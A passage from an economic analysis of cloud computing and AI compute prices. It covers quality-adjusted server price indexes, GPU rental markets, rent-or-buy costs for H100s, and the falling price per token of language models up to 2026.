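ln(P) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + δD

P is the hourly price, and the X terms describe the machine's processor power, memory, disk, operating system and location. D is 0 in the first quarter and 1 in the second. The b terms measure how much more a better machine costs, so δ measures the price change for a machine of the same quality. In the first quarter of 2014, δ was −0.329 for servers. Since e^(−0.329) = 0.72, a server of the same quality became 28% cheaper.

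In a typical quarter, b was 0.63 for memory and 0.21 for processor power. If Amazon had doubled memory and processor power at the same hourly rate, the quality-adjusted price would have fallen by 44%, because 2^(0.63 + 0.21) = 1.79 and 1 ÷ 1.79 = 0.56. Storage needed no such adjustment because a terabyte was the same amount of storage in 2016 as in 2009.

| Product | Yearly fall to end of 2013 | Yearly fall, 2014–16 | Yearly fall, whole period | Whole period, compounded |
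|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| Databases (from 2010) | 3.3% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| Storage | 12.1% | 25.1% | 17.3% | 21.5% (first terabyte) |

The last column comes from compounding the chapter's quarterly figures, which don't match its published averages. The server index falls from 100 to 48.7 in 7.75 years, or 8.9% a year. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2016 it falls 14.5% a year, so the change of pace in 2014 was sharper than in the published averages.

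All these figures are for on-demand capacity at list prices. Byrne and colleagues had no sales data, so a server type that few customers rented counts as much as a popular one. They also suspect that many customers saw faster declines for a while, as they learned to use Amazon's discounts for commitment and volume.

### Microsoft and Google post their prices

Prices fell in steps and did not change in most quarters. The largest drop came in early 2014, when Amazon replaced most of its server types with better ones at roughly the old rates. It also cut the price of the first terabyte of storage from 8.5 cents per gigabyte per month to 3 cents. The database price index fell 41% in the following quarter.

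Microsoft started posting its cloud prices online in early 2014, and Google did so later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon cut its prices partly in response. The timing fits, but this is a single episode, and Amazon had already cut most storage prices by about a quarter in early 2013.

How a price cut affected server purchases depends on why Amazon made it. If Amazon cut prices because a new generation of servers did more work, those servers would handle part of customers' extra use. If it accepted a lower margin instead, each server did the same work as before, and any extra use required more servers.

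### Revenue growth without an elasticity

Amazon reported that its cloud sales grew 49% in 2014, 70% in 2015 and 55% in 2016. It said sales grew mainly because customers used more, though lower prices partly offset this.

Between 2014 and 2016, revenue rose 2.64-fold while the average quality-adjusted price of a server fell 13%, so customers bought about three times as much. If the price cut caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 8. The same calculation with database prices, which fell by a third, gives about 3.4. The estimates for rented cloud machines that Hull and Sattath collected are lower, from about 0.5 to 1.2. Even at 1.2, the 13% price cut would explain only an 18% rise in use.

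The yearly pattern doesn't fit a simple price response either. Server and storage prices did not change between the spring of 2014 and the end of 2015, yet Amazon's sales grew fastest in 2015. Fortune (2015) reported growth of nearly 82% in the second quarter of that year. Customers may have been reacting late to the 2014 price cuts, since moving a company's software takes months or years. But such fast growth at constant prices also suggests that demand was rising for other reasons.

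Cloud sales also grew because more companies adopted the cloud. *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) cites figures showing that the share of European companies using the cloud rose from 18% in 2014 to 41% in 2021. Firms that join because their competitors have, or because their engineers have learned how, add to sales even if prices don't fall. Amazon was also adding services that the three price indexes leave out.

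Some of the growth came from existing work that moved to the cloud. US revenue for the whole data processing and hosting industry grew only 8% in 2015 and 10% in 2016, according to census figures that Byrne and colleagues quote. Amazon's sales can grow much faster partly because it takes customers from older hosting companies and runs programs that firms used to run on their own servers, neither of which adds to the total amount of computing.

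Amazon gave one direct indication of how fast use of its cloud grew. AIwire (2014) reported that usage rose 90% in the year to the second quarter of 2014, while revenue in the segment containing the cloud business rose 36.5%. Those figures imply that the average price per unit of use fell 28% and that the elasticity was about 1.9. But the segment also included advertising, and Amazon's finance chief described the usage measure only as "almost a proxy similar to unit growth".

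### Fewer price cuts and longer contracts

Cloud price cuts peaked in early 2014 and then slowed, according to Deutsche Bank research reported in *The Era of Cloud Price Discounts Is Fading* (Darrow, 2016). The bank expected cloud companies' profit margins to improve because their own costs were still falling. Amazon still announced seven cuts in the last quarter of 2016. According to CRN's *King Of The Cloud*, Amazon's finance chief told investors that the cuts had not slowed growth, though several had been in force for only a month.

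After that, list prices for ordinary servers hardly moved. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics applied a similar regression to Amazon's prices from mid-2017 to mid-2019. It found no change in six of the eight quarters, a fall of about 3% in one and a rise of about 7% in another. Neither change was statistically significant. S&P Global's *In Q3'21, hyperscale cloud providers changed 300,000 pricing line items* (2022) describes benchmark prices as almost unchanged that quarter, despite the changes to individual items.

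*Appendix F*, a pricing study by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, covers the prices Microsoft's customers actually paid from 2018 to 2022. Most products became cheaper after inflation, but 30% to 50% of products in each major service became more expensive. The CMA put little weight on these results, partly because it could not adjust for quality.

FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud's New Normal*, an opinion piece by a specialist in cloud costs, notes that Amazon's standard storage has cost 2.3 cents per gigabyte since December 2016, even though disks kept getting cheaper. The hourly rate for a common type of server fell from 35 cents in its first generation to 19.2 cents in its fifth and sixth, then began to rise. Newer processors do more work per hour, but a customer whose server is mostly idle doesn't benefit from a faster one.

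For several years the cloud companies' costs fell, but they passed on little of the saving in their list prices, and spending still grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes a forecast that worldwide spending on public cloud services would rise from $270 billion in 2020 to $332 billion in 2021. Price cuts on ordinary servers can explain little of that increase.

Customers could still pay less by reserving servers in advance. A reservation at a 40% discount saves money if the customer needs the server more than 60% of the time. Large companies also negotiated private discounts in return for spending a minimum amount over several years.

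Cloud companies don't publish the split between long-term commitments and pay-per-use, so it is hard to measure how far customers shifted. The best clue is in Amazon's later annual reports. The value of customers' long-term commitments that Amazon had not yet delivered, most of them for cloud services, grew 2.2-fold, from about $50 billion at the end of 2020 to $110 billion at the end of 2022, while yearly cloud sales grew 1.8-fold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, saw pay-per-use pricing becoming more common as cloud companies tried to attract small customers. Both can be true if large customers were signing contracts while small ones paid per use.

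Commitment moves the cost of idle machines to the customer, so the cloud company can buy servers with less risk.

### Firms that went back to their own servers

Dropbox is the best-known company to have moved a large, steady load from the cloud to its own machines. It reported saving about $75 million over 2016 and 2017, after the cost of its own equipment. In 2016, it spent $92.5 million less on outside data centres and $53 million more on its own, so its net saving was about 43% of the cut in outside spending. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, rose from 33% in 2015 to 67% in 2017, though paying customers and revenue also grew in those years.

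37signals, the small software company behind the project-management tool Basecamp, announced in October 2022 that it would leave the cloud, where it was spending $3.2 million a year. It bought about $700,000 of Dell servers. Two years later, its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson said that its cloud bill had fallen to $1.3 million and that he expected the move to save more than $10 million over five years. The remaining bill was for storage that a contract required the company to keep until 2025. Heinemeier Hansson also said that the team running the servers had not grown.

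The saving looks real, but it depended on the company's circumstances. The new servers fitted into racks and power supplies that 37signals already paid for, and it already employed people who knew how to run them. A start-up would have to pay for both. 37signals' customers also use the software at predictable times, so the company could decide how many servers to buy with little risk.

Companies that stayed in the cloud give reasons besides price. When Netflix finished moving to Amazon in 2016, it said cost had not been the main reason. It valued being able to add thousands of servers within minutes and to run in several parts of the world. It also said its cloud cost per video started was a fraction of the cost in its own data centre, because it no longer had to keep so much spare capacity. Netflix was growing fast and 37signals had a stable business, so they can both be right.

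These departures were small compared with the move to the cloud. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that hyperscalers housed 8% of US servers in 2014 and 25% in 2020. Colocation centres, where companies often put servers they own, as 37signals does, housed another 12% in 2014 and 32% in 2020.

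A firm that leaves the cloud has to buy enough servers for its own peak demand, while the cloud company can rent the servers the firm was using to other customers. Leaving therefore tends to raise the number of machines in use for the same work.

### The missing investment

Cloud companies spent heavily on data centres throughout these years. The Federal Reserve's *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment, Accessible Data* (2017) puts the capital spending of the large US cloud companies at $10.6 billion in 2009 and $19.8 billion in 2011. By the mid-2010s it was about $50 billion a year. Yet official US statistics recorded $13 billion less private investment in IT equipment in 2015 than in 2007.

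Byrne and colleagues give two main explanations, with opposite implications for hardware makers. The first is that rented servers are used more fully, which lets total investment fall while computing grows. The research firm IDC estimated that the number of virtual machines per physical server in the United States rose nearly 12% a year from 2007 to 2013, which would roughly double the number over that period.

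The second explanation is that the statistics missed some of the equipment. Google and Facebook designed their own servers and had contract manufacturers make them. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017), in *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment*, think statisticians often recorded these servers as electronic components, which count as supplies a firm uses up, like electricity, rather than as investment. Their evidence is that US providers of IT services bought $58 billion of electronics as supplies in 2015, about twice as much as in 2007, and sold no finished electronics.

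Counting those components as investment turns the $13 billion fall into an $18 billion rise. This rough estimate values the servers at the cost of their parts, which is probably too low, but it also assumes that all the parts went into equipment. Purchases of components rose faster at telecommunications companies than at cloud companies, although the soaring capital spending was at the cloud companies. Byrne and colleagues suspect that official categories blur the two industries.

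Other differences also contribute. Capital spending includes buildings, such as the $1.9 billion Manhattan office that Google bought in 2010, and data centres abroad, which US investment figures leave out.

Server counts help to weigh the two explanations. According to Shehabi and colleagues, suppliers shipped between 2.8 and 3.4 million servers a year in the United States from the mid-2000s to 2016, with no clear growth. Because computing was growing quickly, flat shipments support the utilization explanation. But IDC also reported that the value of servers sold to US firms fell 11% a year from 2004 to 2016, or about three quarters in total. With shipments flat, the average server price would have had to fall by about as much. It seems more likely that the sales figures left out some of the machines that cloud companies designed for themselves, as the second explanation predicts.

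### More computing on about the same electricity

Electricity use is another check on how much hardware was running. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) calculates the world total from the number of servers, disks and network devices and the power each one draws. It estimates that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, about 1% of the world's electricity. Koomey, a co-author, summarizes the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), and Axios reported the same growth figures in *Study* (2020).

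| World data centres, 2010 to 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | × 26 |
| Internet traffic | × 11 |
| Compute instances (virtual machines) | × 6.5 |
| Physical servers | × 1.3 |
| Electricity use | × 1.06 |

The largest cause was that each physical server ran about five times as many virtual machines. Servers also did more calculation per unit of electricity, disks stored almost ten times as much, and operators wasted less power on cooling. The ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment fell by 25%.

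Companies that ran their own servers wasted much of their capacity because the servers were mostly idle. Shehabi and colleagues assume that in 2014 a server in a company's own data centre was busy 11% of the time and one at a hyperscaler 45%, and that an idle server still drew 51% of its maximum power. If power rises linearly with load, the company's server draws 56% of its maximum and the hyperscaler's 73%, so the hyperscaler's server does about four times the work for about 30% more electricity.

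The growth in compute instances is only a rough measure of growth in computing, because virtual machines vary in size and an operator can replace one with ten smaller ones. The electricity figure is also disputed. *How much energy do data centers use*, a review of 258 estimates, cites an estimate that data centres in the European Union used 53.9 TWh in 2010 and 76.8 TWh in 2018. If that is right, the EU added 23 TWh, and the rest of the world would have had to cut its use by 12 TWh to match the total given by Masanet and colleagues. The two estimates can hardly both be right unless they count different equipment. Even 40% growth in electricity use would be small next to a several-fold rise in computing use.

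### Why purchases and electricity use rose again

Data centres in the United States used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Use began to climb in 2017 and reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The laboratory has since slightly lowered its figures for recent years. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates worldwide use at 485 TWh in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is well over twice the 2018 figure from Masanet and colleagues, though the two estimates may not count exactly the same things.

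Shehabi and colleagues give two reasons why data centre electricity use began to rise in 2017: the total number of servers started to grow, and servers with GPUs for AI became numerous enough to matter. The GPU servers explain most of the later surge, since one with eight GPUs can draw several kilowatts, many times as much as an ordinary server. They explain less of the initial rise, because US data centres received half a million GPUs or fewer a year until 2019, and AI servers made up only 1.6 million of the 21 million installed at the end of 2020.

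US shipments of ordinary servers also rose steadily after 2016 and passed 6.5 million in 2022, about twice their earlier level. Many of the additional machines had one processor instead of two, so the number of servers grew faster than the number of processors. Companies also kept servers longer, for an estimated 5.7 years by 2023 compared with 4.4 years before 2020. That alone would increase the number of installed servers by 30%, even if companies bought no more each year than before.

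Purchases likely began to follow use partly because the easy gains in server utilization had run out. Moving a program from a server that is 11% busy to one that is 45% busy cuts the number of machines it needs by three quarters, but a firm can do that only once. Shehabi and colleagues expect utilization at hyperscalers to rise only from 45% in 2014 to 50% in 2027. Once most of the work has moved, further growth in use requires faster processors or more machines.

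Masanet and colleagues thought that efficiency gains could hold data centers' electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing, if industry and governments kept pushing for them. At computing's 2010 to 2018 growth rate, that doubling would have taken about three years. But US data centers' electricity use grew 18% a year from 2018 to 2023.

US server shipments were 5.9 million in 2024, fewer than in 2022, but electricity use kept rising because more of the new servers contained GPUs.

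## Renting GPUs and renting models, 2012 to 2024

The GPUs that drove up data centres' electricity use after 2017 were originally developed for video games. A game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate each pixel independently of the others. A GPU therefore has hundreds of simple processors working in parallel, while an ordinary processor (a CPU) takes most steps one after another. Gamers bought these chips in large numbers, and according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, competition in that market drove down their price.

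### What Nvidia expected

In the 2000s Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, wanted to sell them for calculations other than graphics. Until 2007 programmers had to rewrite such problems as a series of drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Nvidia's answer was CUDA, a set of tools for programming GPUs in the standard language C, which it announced in 2006 and released as a public test version in February 2007. NVIDIA (2007) recommended CUDA for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. NVIDIA (2011) promoted its scientific chips for climate modelling, space exploration and medical imaging, and pointed to a Chinese supercomputer, then the world's fastest, that used more than 7,000 of them.

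Investors doubted that this market was worth the cost. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, though the financial crisis accounts for part of that. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

The investment in GPUs eventually paid off because of neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. To train a network, a computer runs an example through it, compares the output with the right answer and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this for millions of examples. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU can divide among its many small processors as easily as it divides the pixels of an image.

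Researchers had known the main method for training neural networks for decades before it succeeded. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the delay largely on hardware. CPUs had to fetch numbers from memory through a single channel, which was too slow for large networks. Several groups designed chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost of custom silicon. By the time researchers turned to GPUs, sales to gamers had already covered that cost.

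Hooker calls neural networks an "entirely unimagined use case" for GPUs. That fits Nvidia's sales material, but Hooker also cites papers by researchers who had tried this use as early as 2004. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

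### What besides price it needed

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group, by then at Stanford, finished ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. Li had calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label them. The group instead hired people by the task through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace for small jobs, and finished in two years. From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest to recognize the objects in about 1.4 million of the photographs.

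Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the 2012 contest with a neural network later named AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards in a bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). A full training run took five to six days. AlexNet's five guesses included the correct label for about 85% of the pictures, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

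Cheap GPUs had been on sale for years by then, and the other ingredients had also been tried separately. Yann LeCun's networks of the 1990s had much the same design as AlexNet and were good enough to read bank cheques, but one of them had only 60,000 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. The first two ImageNet contests had the data, but the winners used other methods and barely improved. In 2011 a Swiss group won four image contests with a network trained on GPUs, but the collections of pictures were smaller, and most of the field carried on as before. This suggests that low prices were necessary but far from sufficient, although we can't tell from a single history how long the same result would have taken on other hardware.

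Measuring the price elasticity of demand for GPUs up to 2011 would have been little help in predicting what came next. Lower prices had made the AlexNet experiment affordable, but its result caused the jump in demand by shifting the demand curve. Nvidia took some time to see how large the shift was. In February 2013, four months after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, the company named a handheld games console and a system for running graphics in data centres as its new pillars of long-term growth (NVIDIA, 2013).

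By January 2016 the company had changed its mind. Huang, in *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, an essay by Nvidia's chief executive, counted more than 3,400 companies working with Nvidia on neural networks, up nearly 35-fold in two years. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were renting out GPUs by then. Huang's favourite comparison was a Google network that had learned to recognize cats using 2,000 CPUs, work that researchers at Stanford and Nvidia matched with 12 GPUs. (Hooker's version of the story has four GPUs.)

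### Training a model and answering its users

Training soon required more hardware than a researcher could keep at home. AlphaZero, a Google program, learned the board game Go by playing 140 million games against itself on 5,000 processors over two weeks, according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021). That run used 1.7 million processor-hours, while one run of AlexNet used fewer than 300 GPU-hours. Training the largest language models took thousands of GPUs for weeks or months.

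Unlike the New York Times's 100 rented servers, which made PDFs separately, these GPUs have to work together. Usually, each group of GPUs processes its own share of the examples, and at every step all the groups exchange their proposed changes to the parameters. None can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so the GPUs have to run at the same time, in the same place, with very fast connections between them. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes servers of eight GPUs in which each GPU has its own 400-gigabit link to a network used only for this traffic.

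One fault can stop the whole run. Patel and Nishball found that a very good operator of 512 GPUs had a failure about once a week. If failures rise in proportion to size, a run on 16,000 GPUs has one about every five hours. Some faults freeze a run for half an hour before the software detects them, which wastes 256 GPU-hours on a cluster of 512.

A training run gives a cloud company a steady load while it lasts, but it uses a very large number of GPUs at once. Suppose ten developers each need 1,000 linked GPUs half of the time, at unrelated times. They use 5,000 on average, but a company that wants to cover two standard deviations above the average needs about 8,200, and on average 61% of them are busy. If 10,000 small customers each need one GPU half of the time, also at unrelated times, average use is again 5,000, but 5,100 GPUs are enough and on average 98% of them are busy.

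Answering users' questions, which engineers call inference or serving, is much closer to the second case. One server can usually hold the whole model and answer a question in seconds without communicating with other servers. Demand rises and falls through the day, as it does for a website, and sellers can pool it across time zones.

Serving can also use cheaper hardware. Cheah, who co-founded a company that serves AI models, notes in *$2 H100s* (late 2024) that Nvidia's L40S chip offered a third of the performance of its best training chip for a fifth of the price, but worked poorly when a job had to span several servers. Cheah also describes switching GPUs between models within seconds, so that thousands of rarely used models can share the same machines.

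### Paying by the token

A company that wanted to use a language model in 2023 could rent GPUs and run the model itself. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, generally rented the best chips in whole servers of eight GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, a server cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A firm whose requests kept the server busy 1% of the time had to either pay for the whole month or start and stop the server, which made its customers wait while the model loaded.

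From 2020, companies could send text over the internet to a model that someone else ran and pay by the token. They did not have to rent GPUs or employ engineers who knew how to run them. The seller bore the cost of idle GPUs and could spread it over thousands of customers.

Demirer and colleagues explain how token prices depend on the computation required. The tokens a customer sends are fairly cheap because the model can process them all in one pass. The tokens it generates cost more because it has to produce them one at a time. Some models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and sellers that bill for this separately charge the most for it. Sellers give a large discount on repeated text, such as a long set of instructions, if they have stored the result of processing it.

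Like renting servers, paying by the token could raise or lower hardware purchases, because it also brings in firms that would never have rented a GPU. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that companies were spending $3.5 billion a year on this kind of access at the start of 2025. Most of those companies probably would not have run models on their own GPUs, though nobody has measured how many.

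### Who sold what

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sold tokens from their own models, which usually ran on a hyperscaler's machines. Hyperscalers sold both GPU time and tokens, with Microsoft offering OpenAI's models and Amazon and Google offering Anthropic's. Some developers, including Meta, released their models for anyone to download, and specialists such as Together AI competed to serve these "open-weight" models cheaply.

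The largest neoclouds were CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius. Patel and Nishball tracked a couple of dozen smaller ones, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none installed yet. Hyperscalers could borrow more cheaply than neoclouds but charged much more, partly because their customers already kept their data and software there. Resellers owned no GPUs and matched people who had spare ones with people who wanted them. OpenRouter did something similar for tokens, offering hundreds of models through one connection for a fee of about 5%.

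Some venture capital firms set up clusters for the start-ups they backed. These were among the few places where a small company could get 512 or 1,000 linked GPUs for a short time, and the start-ups paid partly in shares.

Several of these sellers could charge for the same GPU. In 2024 Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs from neoclouds, enough to rent about 110,000 of them continuously at $2.50 an hour. Adding up the revenue of all these sellers to estimate demand will count many GPU-hours more than once.

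### The shortage of 2023 and the slide of 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 chip arrived the following March. Sellers said it was three times as powerful as its predecessor for twice the price, which would make each calculation a third cheaper. Investors put billions of dollars into start-ups that wanted to train their own models, and so many buyers wanted the H100 at once that customers waited six months or more for delivery. Cheah says that H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8, and that by August 2024 small amounts of time were selling at auction for $1 to $2 an hour.

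*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers, gives a more consistent record. All prices are in dollars per H100 per hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q1 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
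| Q3 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |

The contract prices cover the middle half of the market, and the contracts usually require a quarter of the payment upfront. The composite index is much higher because it combines prices from many sellers and gives the most weight to hyperscalers.

One-year rents fell by about a third between the second half of 2023 and the end of 2024, and the composite index fell by 41%. Cheah's title refers to a fall of three quarters, from $8 to $2, but this compares what desperate customers paid at the peak with what owners of spare capacity accepted for short rentals. The shortage affected customers who could commit for a year more through long waits than through high prices.

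Rents fell partly because late deliveries finally arrived and partly because fewer customers were training models from scratch. Open-weight models had become good enough that most start-ups and companies adapted an existing model instead. This usually took one server and seldom more than four, while training a new model took at least 16. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed clusters of 16 servers or more, and that more than 50 such clusters existed. Reusing models was a large efficiency gain that reduced demand for hardware in this part of the market, because dozens of firms no longer had to repeat the same training run. But cheaper models also brought more users, and Cheah saw demand for serving and adapting them grow.

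### Why large developers signed long contracts

Cheah recalls that in 2023 cloud companies pushed customers to sign for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, often with at least half paid up front. The typical one-year prices that SemiAnalysis reports are well below that, so the customers who signed were probably the most eager buyers. Three years at $4 an hour comes to $105,000 per GPU, about twice what it cost to own one. Customers paid this because signing moved them to the front of the queue, and a start-up that trained its model first had a better chance of raising more money.

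Some customers finished training within a year and had no further use for the GPUs. A customer with two years left on a contract at $4 an hour still owed about $70,000 per GPU and could recover at most $35,000 by subletting it at $2 an hour. Many sublet anyway, since they owed the money either way, and this pushed rents down further.

The largest developers had better reasons to commit to long contracts. They needed tens of thousands of linked GPUs, and no company keeps that many idle for hourly rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) adds that a long contract gave them a say in the design of the cluster. The contract also let a neocloud borrow the money to build the cluster, because lenders could count on the rent. Sometimes a hyperscaler signed the contract and rented the GPUs to the developer, so that the neocloud could borrow on the hyperscaler's credit.

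Others, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, built their own data centres because the clusters they could rent were too small for their next models and they had enough work to keep their own machines busy around the clock. Cheah also mentions an accounting advantage, since purchased servers count as assets while rent is an expense. But the servers lose value every year, and that loss also counts as an expense, which reduces the advantage.

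### Renting or owning an H100 at the end of 2024

Cheah puts the cost of buying, installing and maintaining an H100 at about $50,000 over five years, before electricity. Patel and Nishball put the purchase and network alone at $283,000 to $318,000 for an eight-GPU server without storage, or $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU. At $50,000 plus 15 cents an hour for power and cooling, the owner pays about $1.30 for every hour of the five years, whether or not the GPU is busy.

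With on-demand capacity at $3.00 and a one-year contract at $2.00, the cost of each useful hour is:

| | GPU busy 90% of the time | GPU busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own | $1.44 | $13.00 |
| One-year contract | $2.22 | $20.00 |
| On-demand | $3.00 | $3.00 |

A developer that trains models all year saves about half by owning its GPUs instead of renting them. A firm with an occasional job pays more than four times as much if it owns. By the rent-or-buy formula, owning and renting cost the same when the GPU is busy 43% of the time. If the occasional job is answering questions with a standard model, paying by the token will probably be cheaper than owning or renting a GPU.

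The owner's figure leaves out interest and depends on the GPU still being worth running in its fifth year. Borrowing the $50,000 at 10% raises the cost to about $1.65 an hour and the break-even utilization to 55%. If the GPU is obsolete after three years, owning costs $2.05 an hour even without interest, slightly more than the contract price.

Expected rents matter just as much. If one-year rents had kept falling by 30% a year from $2.00, a customer who signed a new contract every year would have paid an average of $1.11 over five years, less than an owner's cost of $1.30 even if the GPU were always busy. Cloud companies that had just bought H100s would have lost money on them, which is why Cheah advised readers to rent. One-year rents rose again in early 2026, which benefited those who had bought.

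## Token prices and token use, 2020 to 2026

Token prices have fallen much faster than GPU rents. In 2021 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for the largest version of GPT-3, the first model it sold by the token. In March 2023 it released GPT-3.5 Turbo, a better model, at $2 per million. Two weeks later it launched GPT-4, which cost $30 per million tokens sent and $60 per million generated. Customers could now get at least GPT-3's quality for a thirtieth of the old price, but OpenAI's best model still cost about as much as in 2021.

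### Prices for a fixed level of performance

Demirer and colleagues tracked this using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines eight benchmarks, in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, into one score out of 100. They grouped models by score and recorded the lowest price at which any model in each group was sold. For GPT-4's group, the thousandfold fall over two years equals 97% a year. In the fastest decade in Nordhaus's history of computing, prices fell 52% a year. Prices for models as good as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have dropped at least as quickly.

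The fall in the lowest price overstates what most buyers gained. The cheapest model in a group tends to be open-weight, and open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score. Yet they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025 on OpenRouter, the marketplace that provided most of the study's data. Buyers may trust closed models more, or the benchmarks may not measure something buyers care about. If the same gap applied to GPT-4's group, the price for a customer who used only closed models would have fallen roughly a hundredfold.

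OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) estimates how fast the cost per task is falling. It reports that Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost, a fall of about 94% in a year. Cost per task is in principle a better measure than cost per token, because a model with cheap tokens may need more of them to finish a task. But this is OpenAI's estimate for its own product.

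Sellers have mostly lowered prices by releasing new models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by use, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, which several companies compete to sell. Amazon had done much the same with servers when it offered a better machine at the same hourly rate.

### What customers paid

Through 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million tokens sent and $2 to $4 per million generated, with no lasting fall. Over the year, the quality score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 to 44. In December, models scoring ten points higher tended to be priced almost 50% higher, so customers were spending the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues could not observe discounts for repeated text, so the prices customers actually paid may have fallen slightly.

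Few customers bought the highest-scoring models. Ninety percent of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or lower, when the top model scored above 70. The average score was 51 for models used by programmers and 32 for models used by translators.

The average price paid also fell in 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September, according to figures from Ramp, a company whose software manages corporate spending. On OpenRouter, the average price of a paid token fell 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026).

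| Measure | Period | Fall | Equivalent yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level (Demirer and colleagues) | two years to 2025 | 99.9% | 97% |
| Cost per task at last year's best level (OpenAI) | year to July 2026 | 94% | 94% |
| Price of a token, from the data firm Silicon Data (Rogelberg) | 2023 to June 2026 | over 90% | about 50% |
| Token costs, from the consultancy Bain (Rogelberg) | year to December 2025 | 50% | 50% |
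| Average price firms paid, from Ramp (Roytburg) | March to September 2026 | 41% | 65% |
| Average price on OpenRouter (EconoTimes) | January to November 2026 | 83% | 87% |

Only the first two rows compare prices at a fixed level of performance. The last two mix changes in price with changes in what customers bought. Bain's halving and the flat average found by Demirer and colleagues cover the same year. They probably differ because Bain compared prices for similar models, while the flat average includes customers' move to better ones.

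### Token volumes, and what one marketplace represents

OpenRouter's volume rose from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, according to *State of AI* by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) counts 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, a 46-fold rise. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the total for October 2026 at 790 trillion, 37% more than in September and nearly 25 times as much as in January.

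OpenRouter's chief operating officer estimated that it handled roughly 1% of the world's use of AI models when it was processing about 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. In October 2025, OpenAI's service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, several times OpenRouter's volume at the time. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* notes that Google was already processing 32.7 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, including those in its own products.

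Token counts for other companies are rough. Tunguz, an investor, lists Microsoft's Foundry service at 57 billion tokens a day in April 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite 100 trillion for the second quarter of that year, or about 1.1 trillion a day, which is 19 times as much.

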